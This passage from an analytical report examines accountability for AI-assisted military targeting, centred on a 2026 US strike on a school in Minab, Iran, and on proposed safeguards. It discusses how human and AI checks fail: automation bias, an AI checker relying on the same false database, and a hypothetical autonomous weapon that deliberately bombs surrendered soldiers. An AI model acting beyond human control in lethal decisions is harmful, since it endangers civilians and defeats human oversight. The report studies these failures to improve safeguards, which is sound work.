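| State responsibility | Depends on how the state maintained the database | Strong case | Strong case |

If there was no warning sign, the main question is whether a prudent officer would have asked for the date. If other colonels routinely ask for it, the missing date was itself a warning sign.

When a colonel does not act on a warning, investigators need to know whether the colonel overlooked it or read it and went ahead. Overlooking it could be negligent. If the colonel knew that the procedure required a new picture and deliberately went ahead without one, the dereliction was willful.

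With only 20 seconds per file, the colonel can argue that no prudent officer could have done more. A prosecutor could reply that the colonel should have refused to approve files without checking them. But the maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a superior's specific lawful order is five years' confinement, or death in wartime. The law excuses people who refuse a plainly illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, but an order to work faster is not plainly illegal. A formal objection would be safer than refusing, and would make it harder for the general to claim ignorance.

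The general could be charged with dereliction for their own decision, because the duty to take feasible precautions applies to those who plan attacks. In practice, though, the general's superiors would have to pursue the case, and they may have wanted the higher pace.

### Suppliers and integrators

The company that built the software is harder to hold legally responsible. Crootof writes that US military contractors are protected from product liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused by defective goods. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses instead. Contractors still have a reason to make dependable products, because they want more contracts, but this incentive works only if the customer discovers the defect and cares about it. A supplier therefore loses no business over a strike that nobody recognises as a mistake.

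Criminal law offers little more. Bo asks when programmers could be guilty of committing or contributing to a war crime, and expects the answer to depend on what they could foresee. Suppose the ranking software ignores the age of records because an engineer didn't think about it. That is far from intending to kill civilians. The case would be stronger if the engineer knew about the danger and concealed it, but a prosecutor would still have to trace the deaths back through the decisions of the analyst and the colonel.

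*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit AI systems into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures. Integrators have to explain the users' needs to the developers and the system's limits to the users. The paper argues that after a failure, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. It is about decisions to go to war, but integrators could also be overlooked after targeting errors.

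In the garage case, for example, the database might hold the date of the identification and the language model might be able to report it, but the colonel would never see the date if the integrator did not connect that field to the model. The developer could truthfully say that the model worked, and the colonel that the screen showed no date. If the integrator is a service member, Article 92 could apply. It would not normally cover a contractor's civilian employee, so the armed force would have to rely on the contract.

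A legal review before deployment might catch such faults. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Scharf and Bazzy think that systems such as Lavender and the Gospel need such a review, but Israel has not ratified the protocol. States can also argue that software that only provides information is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

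### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine shaped the decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for such a gap in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. Sparrow assumes that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers an autonomous weapon that learns from experience and deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

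Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned about the risk and could not predict what the machine would learn, or the commander, whose orders did not determine the machine's choice. He argues that blaming the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, and compares them with child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible for what they do.

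The argument does not easily apply to decision-support systems, because the colonel's approval determines whether the strike happens. It becomes more relevant if the colonel has only 20 seconds and no access to the sources, but then whoever set that pace may be responsible.

Heller argues that a gap in criminal responsibility created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. For example, a normally reliable cruise missile can malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible.

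Wrongful strikes for which nobody is at fault can be measured by their number or by their share of all wrongful strikes, and AI could lower the number while raising the share. In an invented example, an army makes 50 wrongful strikes without AI, and nobody is at fault for 40 of them (80%). With AI it makes 20, and nobody is at fault for 18 (90%). Someone who cares most about victims will prefer the army with AI, but someone who thinks that a person must be answerable for each wrongful death may not.

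Bo replies that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors for such a comparison. Bo also doubts that the existing gap is inevitable, and attributes it partly to laws aimed at intentional harm and to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm.

### Whether the gap is a choice

Filler argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. Leaders decide which system to use, what limits to set and when to authorise attacks, so they exercise judgement long before a particular strike. The general's order to process 180 files an hour supports this view. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if a well-controlled system would have saved civilians.

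An armed force can choose who must answer for a strike by naming an officer in advance and removing that officer if things go badly wrong, but naming an officer does not make them guilty. If everyone took proper care and the record was still wrong, imprisoning the named officer would be punishment without fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which is liability without fault, as a solution for AI. Filler's argument is therefore convincing about who must answer for a strike, but much less convincing about criminal punishment.

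Even when a gap results from a choice, the people who could close it may not want to. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and removed other senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct. The organization says these removals undermined legal oversight of combat operations. If so, leaders chose to weaken some of the people best placed to object to a bad targeting process.

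### Paying victims without proving fault

In the 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued that nobody should face criminal punishment if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the point to war in general, where no one is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians it affects. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and Crootof proposes an international system under which states would compensate civilians for harm whether or not the attack was lawful.

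This would spare the mechanics' families from having to prove what the colonel knew or how the language model worked. They would have to show only that the strike caused the deaths and that the dead were civilians. After Kunduz, US commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, but these were gestures of sympathy that the recipients had no right to demand.

Crootof also expects compensation to give armed forces a reason to prevent accidents. The strength of that reason depends on how much the state pays and how many mistakes come to light. In an invented example, one target file in 100 is wrong, a wrong strike kills six civilians, and a further check of each file costs $5,000. If the state pays $5,000 per death, skipping the check adds an expected $300 in compensation (1% of $30,000), so the check costs more than it saves. If the state pays $500,000 per death,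 the expected compensation is $30,000 and the check saves money. But if only one wrong strike in ten leads to a claim, the expected compensation falls to $3,000, and skipping the check is again cheaper.

A rich state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and the states that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to join. Crootof acknowledges that compensation would not eliminate accidents. It could still help reveal them, because survivors often know at once that the dead were civilians, and compensation would give them a reason to report the strike and an office obliged to hear them.

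## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, American forces destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. According to people briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry, US targeting data still listed it as military. The record had gone out of date in much the same way as the one in the invented bus garage example.

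### The morning of the strike

Reporters have had to work mostly from outside Iran, which kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet on the first day of the war. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) draws on video, satellite images and interviews, including some with people in contact with the victims' families. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives aged six and seven, who told him their father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

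The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes a parent, Abdollah Karyanipak, who said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. He lost two sons, aged seven and eight. The New York Times (2026) found that missiles hit the neighbouring base again within about two hours of the first strikes, which might explain the difference.

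The physical evidence suggests that US forces aimed at the school rather than hitting it by accident while attacking something else. In CNA's terms, that would make the strike a misidentification rather than collateral damage. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* identified at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, which hit the school and at least six buildings in the Guard's compound. Reuters found nothing else struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March.

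A verified video shows a missile hitting the base beside the school, with smoke already rising behind it. Four of the five experts Reuters consulted thought it was probably a Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from ships and submarines. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead vary:

| Source of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
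| Hospital doctors, end of the first day | At least 108 bodies | Not stated |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, of whom 157 named | 123 |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |

The Associated Press received the hospital figure through a resident of Minab, and the doctors thought it was too low. The state-media figure may rest on a confusion between the total and the number of children. The Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total, while CNN's account, carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gives 168 as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Airwars has the firmest count because its researchers spent months identifying each victim.

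### From naval base to school

The building's conversion from part of the base to a school was visible in satellite images. Images examined by The New York Times show that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters and the Washington Post date this to 2015. Workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, and coloured murals are visible on the outer walls from 2018. A satellite image from December 2025 shows what seem to be people gathered in the schoolyard.

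The school also had a website with photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, and a local business directory showed its alley with a sign reading "Girls School". Its published address placed it "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit. It belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the Guard, and some pupils were officers' children, but this did not make them or their school a lawful target. Several schools in the network gave addresses in or next to Guard sites. Anyone who compared that website with the list of Guard targets would have had reason to check several of the targets.

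### The analyst's note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, maintains the main targeting database. Each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the office responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had coded the school building as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used this data to create the strike coordinates.

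It is unclear how the building was labeled. One person told the Post that it had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Other accounts describe a naval facility.

An analyst had noticed the mistake before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that in 2019 the analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the staff who developed targets did not know.

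The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what review must follow. If there was no such procedure, the analyst may have done everything the job required.

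Somebody recognised the error about seven years before it killed anyone, so the worry about unrecognised mistakes applies only partly here. That person had no authority over the target list and apparently no reliable way to reach the people who did.

### The checks before the strike

Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking the data the DIA sends them, and are expected to update old data with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

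There is also an optional formal procedure, called target vetting, that tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it.

The most serious allegation came from CNN on 7 July. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that three sources told the network senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. A later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

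If this is true, commanders knew that some of their targets might be wrong, though not that one was a school. Striking anyway would be closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. But the allegation comes from unnamed people, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

Lack of time is a weak excuse for the first day's targets, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. If checking one target against a new picture took two hours (an invented figure), checking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, which 50 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in five days. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their lists.

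The no-strike list of protected places should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams, which help to check that targets are military sites, by 90%. Bryant also said that the list was already known to be out of date while he worked there. The school may therefore have been missing from the list before the cuts, which may have removed a chance to find the omission.

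| When | Who could have noticed | Sign of the error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | The office responsible for the entry | New wall, entrances, play area and murals | Public satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst, who did notice | Changes at the site | Unnamed officials and press reports |
| 2019–2026 | Staff who reviewed the entry | The note, the website and the business listing | The web pages are public; the reviews rest on press reports |
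| Before the war | Senior commanders | Warnings that target data was years old | Three unnamed sources |
| Last 24–48 hours | Final reviewers | The schoolyard in a recent picture | Usual practice; nobody has confirmed what they did |

Commentators disagree about how easily the final reviewers could have seen the mistake. Albergotti writes that they had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current pictures with older ones. Just Security, a national-security law site, describes the sports field and the blue and pink walls as strong visual markers of a school. Both may be right, because a reviewer who has already read "naval facility" above a picture can mistake a painted yard for part of a base. The earlier reviews would have helped little if each started from the same entry. The crew that launched the missile probably could not have noticed the mistake.

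### What Maven is reported to have done

American forces used the Maven Smart System to plan the opening strikes. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing earlier press reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day.

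That count is hard to reconcile with reports, which Woodcock and Dorsey cite, of 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. If both figures were correct, the pace would have fallen to about 60 targets a day for the following week. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a target.

None of this establishes what Maven did with the entry for the school. The Post describes the software as issuing coordinates, while The New York Times reports that officers created the coordinates for this strike from DIA data. Lowell's account in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* could fit both. A former senior defence official told him that specialist analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, and that it may not be looked at again until a strike is considered. Planners can then use Maven, with tools such as Claude, to generate a list of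 targets from the database and reorder it by distance or by the probability of destroying each one.

According to that account, people decided years ago that the building was military, and software may have moved it from a store of old entries to a list for immediate attack. Another former official told the Post that the site was probably on a target list long before Maven. Hundreds of targets were added to the list in the last weeks before the war, and it is not known whether the school was one of them.

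Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A final human decision is compatible with any of these accounts and does not show whether the person deciding could have known that the building was a school.

### Blame in March

Iran blamed the United States at once. According to an official cited by the Associated Press, American forces knew that they had struck the area but needed time to verify that they had hit a school. On 5 March, Reuters (2026) was the first to report that US military investigators believed American forces were responsible.

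Two days later, President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. Lowell traces Trump's claim to an early CIA assessment that the missile's fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk. The agency realised within 24 hours that this was wrong, but Trump had already settled on the explanation. It is not clear when anyone briefed him on the correction. His claim was therefore partly an intelligence error of the same general kind as the strike, in which a decision-maker kept using information that someone else had found to be false.

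By 8 March, the open-source investigators Bellingcat had authenticated the Tomahawk video, ProPublica reports. Trump then suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have Tomahawks too. When a reporter asked why he was the only official blaming Iran, he replied that he didn't "know enough about it" and would accept the inquiry's findings. On 10 March, Hegseth accused Iran of firing missiles from schools, but his office gave the Post no evidence.

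Critics suspected that AI was involved. Reports had linked Anthropic's Claude to the earlier US operation to capture Venezuela's president, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the strikes.

On 11 March, The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and had used outdated data. Investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as a common human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti called the early speculation about AI wrong.

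These sources may well have been right about the database, but they were unnamed, the inquiry was unfinished, and some may have wanted to protect a system they still used every day. They also blamed "human error" by thousands of analysts, which does not identify anyone who has to explain a particular decision.

Human Rights Watch (2026) argued on 12 March that if the attack relied on outdated information, or if changes to the process had weakened oversight, either would suggest a breakdown in checks that US forces had built up over years. It called for those responsible to be held accountable, and prosecuted where appropriate.

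### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

After a significant strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all available imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

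A US official told Cohen that the third stage was meant to be replaced by a thorough investigation, led by someone independent of Central Command and the agencies involved. That reasoning has some merit, since the DIA's own data was under suspicion. But another source said that the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead together, and that the DIA's analysis could have served as evidence.

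Cohen's sources also said that senior leaders avoided the review because they did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. That finding reached the press and angered the White House, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The claim about motive is unproven, but Kruse's dismissal gave the agency a reason not to volunteer another unwelcome finding.

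A general from outside Central Command led the separate investigation and reportedly submitted it in April. Central Command then kept it for further examination because, according to the US official, the failures went back years and involved several layers. Only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, so other units could not learn which kinds of database entry to distrust while commanders were still attacking targets in Iran.

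Trump's position kept changing. Asked in June whether he would hold anyone accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. Late that month he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested that pictures of missile fragments might be AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, had already examined photographs of fragments for Reuters and found no sign of manipulation.

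### The UN mission, Bloomberg and Petraeus

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for two strikes in February, on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

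"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court requires. The finding concerns the conduct of a state's forces and does not convict any officer. In *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a newsletter strongly critical of the administration, Shalev (2026) quotes the mission as finding an "indiscriminate attack" and says the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply.

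In May, Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war (The Intercept, 2026). But the UN mission found a second case, a strike in the same month as Minab. An official interviewed by The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran and asked how Central Command would get through them, since its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The count of one investigation mostly reflects how few allegations Central Command was examining, so other mistakes may have gone undetected.

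Later in September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found over-reliance on AI among several failures behind the strike. A report in the Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also lists outdated intelligence and faults in fast, AI-assisted targeting as causes, but its headline says that the Maven Smart System made the mistake. The investigators' reported finding is narrower, because over-reliance on AI is a failure by the people using it.

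The finding weakens the March accounts that cleared AI altogether, because it is attributed to the investigators, who had by then interviewed the people involved. But the Pentagon has not published it, and the public does not know who relied on the software or for what. An analyst might have assumed that Maven had checked the age of the data, or a commander might have taken a high ranking as confirmation that the site was military.

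In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command and the CIA, said that a human had made the final decision. That is consistent with US policy and with everything reported about Minab. By that account, the approving officer is answerable for the strike, but software may still have shaped what that officer believed.

### Human error and AI error

In one sense, Maven passed on a human error. If somebody had copied the analyst's note into the database in 2019, the school would presumably have been removed from the target list, and Maven would have had no false entry to use.

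Even with the entry wrong, if planners had treated every old entry as unverified until someone looked at a new picture, a reviewer would probably have seen the playground, and the children would have lived. A failure can have two causes when removing either one would have prevented it, so if Maven's speed or polished output was the reason nobody looked, over-reliance on AI also caused the deaths.

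The case for AI as a cause is still the weaker of the two. Staff reportedly reviewed the entry several times over seven years without correcting it, and many of those reviews must have happened under much less pressure than in February 2026. Armed forces also made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin".

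Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have found the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the AI that was in use. The planners had access to software that could read documents and compare images, yet no alert is known to have reached them. Perhaps nobody had set it up to look for schools, which would be a fault in design or integration. Or perhaps it checked for schools and missed this one, which would be a software error, or someone ignored the result, which would be a human error.

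The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. "AI error" directs attention to Palantir and Anthropic, and "human error" to analysts. Neither phrase draws attention to the commanders who allegedly bypassed warnings, or to the officials who went to war with a database from the 1980s whose replacement was years behind schedule.

### Who has been held responsible

Senators from both parties have pressed for the inquiry. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that he expected a full report. In June, Associated Press (2026) reported that the annual defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submitted the unredacted investigation. Twenty-five senators demanded it on 13 July in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), and wrote that Minab might be the US military's largest civilian-casualty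 incident since 1991.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from a site openly hostile to the administration, attributes the story to Bloomberg and says the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

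By early December, after the elections and more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings or announced any discipline, and the administration had not formally accepted blame. The nearest thing to an official admission came on 19 May, when, according to Shalev, Cooper told a hearing that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By comparison, the military took 19 days to admit its mistake after the Kabul drone strike.

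Hegseth has kept his post. *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (Stewart, 2026) describes a video of 5 November in which he called the war "courageous and historic" and promised to fight efforts to impeach him. Five days later, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send an impeachment resolution to a committee (The Dispute Index, *Pete Hegseth impeachment proposals*, 2026). The resolution's eight articles cover Iran, the capture of Venezuela's president and other matters (CBS News, *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?*), and the House made no decision about Minab by sending them to committee.

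So far, the case gives little support to the idea that officers will blame the software. The president blamed the enemy, and the unnamed officials who spoke in March defended the technology and blamed people, much as the Pentagon defended Aegis after the Vincennes. The case gives more support to the fear that nobody will be held accountable for the mistake. The best witness would be the officer who approved the strike, but the Pentagon has not named that officer or disclosed what the officer told the investigators. A strike like this usually needs approval from a three-star commander or someone higher.

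## Which measures help people catch errors and own decisions

Central Command has changed how it reviews targets since the Minab strike, although the Pentagon has not yet published what went wrong. Researchers, members of Congress and officers have proposed other remedies. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on people who approve strikes, so much of the evidence comes from students, pilots and airport screeners.

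### Planting wrong answers

People who rarely meet a wrong file tend to stop looking for one. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed a similar effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Airports counter this with software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage, then shows the screener which ones were fake. A targeting cell could plant false nominations too. One fake for every 50 real nominations would add about 2% to the reviewers' work, and the unit could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If they caught 160 of 200 fakes, their detection rate would be 80%, plus or minus about six percentage points. No public account of Lavender or Maven includes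 a detection rate measured this way.

The software would have to stop any planted fake target from reaching a weapon crew. The fakes would also need to be as varied as real errors, or reviewers would learn to spot only the fakes.

A safer version uses false outputs only in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with advice from a fault-finding program. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The researchers thought such training would reduce over-reliance but might not eliminate it. The West Point cadets may also have benefited from training, though that study did not isolate its effect.

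Hay, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where whole units fight mock battles. Researchers would vary sleep, stress and pace, and compare confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes to see which mislead soldiers most. Testing whole teams matters because automation can change how people talk to each other. In NASA experiments Hay describes, some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, those crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding.

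The mock battles take place anyway, so planting errors in them mainly takes planning, observers and some training time. A commander who expects to be graded on winning may still treat the errors as a nuisance and tell staff to keep moving.

### Dates, sources and confidence scores

Showing the age and source of each claim is a simple way to guard against outdated records. In the garage case, the colonel's screen could show "fuel depot: one photograph, eight years old, no later image checked". The colonel could read that in seconds, but someone would first have to enter the date and connect the field to the display.

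The useful date to display is when somebody last examined the place itself. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it, so a screen that showed only the last review date would have made the entry look up to date. Warnings can also become too common. If 900 of 1,000 files carry an "old data" label, officers will probably ignore it, much as the McCain's crew got used to steering alarms.

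Confidence scores need more caution. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that a trained model produces the answer that best fits its training data. It still produces an answer when the input is unlike anything in that data, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Methods for estimating the uncertainty exist, but they need expertise and computing power, and many commercial systems don't include them.

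A file can also score high on the accuracy of each part and still be unlikely to be entirely correct. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a system that inspects items in up to 30 image patches and classifies each patch correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in an item with 30 patches is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A target summary built from 30 claims would have the same problem.

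An average can also mislead by hiding low accuracy in some conditions. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have changed since then, but an officer looking at a cloudy image still needs to know how accurate the current model is on cloudy images.

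In the Israeli experiments, explanations raised participants' acceptance of AI-supplied intelligence, but the experiments did not show that participants caught more errors. An explanation is more likely to help if it lists missing information, such as a recent picture. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep a readable record of the model's reasoning. They say the record should be faithful, because a model can write a plausible justification that does not match how it reached its answer.

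### Central Command's new checks

When people rely on the same false record, they need evidence from another source to catch the error. An analyst could examine a new image of the site with the database label hidden and identify the building. If the label says "depot" and the analyst says "probably a garage", the file goes back for review. This check might take ten minutes when a recent image exists and much longer when an aircraft has to take one. It can still fail if a garage and a depot look alike from above.

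Central Command's method relies more on software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since February. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

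These changes address the Minab failure directly, but the AI check is only partly independent. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. If the AI check relies on the same database entry that produced the nomination, it may find no inconsistency. A school's website or a new satellite picture would be independent evidence, provided the software gives it enough weight against an official label.

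Suppose 20 wrong targets remain among 1,000 after human review (the figures in this example are invented). A fully independent AI check flags 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the sound ones, giving 16 justified warnings and 49 false ones. Resolving these 65 warnings at half an hour each takes about 33 hours. If the AI relies on the same false records as the reviewers for 10 of the 20 wrong targets, it misses those 10 and flags 80% of the other 10, so it catches only 8 and misses 12.

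Reviewers may then read the absence of a warning as clearance, which is how errors of omission happen. Something like this may have occurred before Minab. Erfan (2026) says in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, which it did not do. The newsletter is hostile to the administration and also relays Bloomberg's findings.

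Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Users who rely on it need to know how often it misses errors, but neither the company nor the Pentagon has published a figure.

Maven also can't correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World. A warning may stop one strike, but the false entry stays in the database for the next planner unless a person changes it. Each warning therefore needs a person responsible for resolving it by a deadline, or it could go unresolved like the analyst's 2019 note about the school.

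More AI has not been proven to reduce civilian harm in general. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not show that AI caused the rise, since many other things can change between two periods of a war. But it does count against the assumption that better software has already made strikes safer.

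### A minimum time for each file

A limit on approvals per hour is meant to prevent the 20-second review. The burden it creates depends on how many officers share the work. In the first 38 days of the Iran war, US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day, with more than 1,000 on the first day. The table shows how many officers working eight-hour shifts would be needed to approve targets at different speeds.

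| Minimum time per file | Officers for an average day | Officers for the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 11 |
| 15 minutes | 11 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 43 | 125 |

These numbers are based on an even flow of files and no breaks, and they leave out the analysts and lawyers. Even so, a force that size could probably staff a 15-minute minimum, especially as officers could have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war. Authority is the harder problem, because a force may not have 11 commanders senior enough to approve the more sensitive strikes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, which would multiply the hours needed.

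No published experiment shows what limit works best. An officer can get around a limit by leaving a file open for 15 minutes without reading it, or a staff can bundle ten buildings into one "target". Urgent cases need an exception because troops under fire cannot wait, but commanders may then start calling everything urgent. An outside reviewer could discourage this by checking a random sample of the exceptions.

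### An officer who can refuse

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would make it harder for those involved to blame someone else afterwards.

Accountability may also improve checking. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) studied people performing a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. This is encouraging, but the participants were not officers approving strikes, and they had the information they needed to catch the mistakes.

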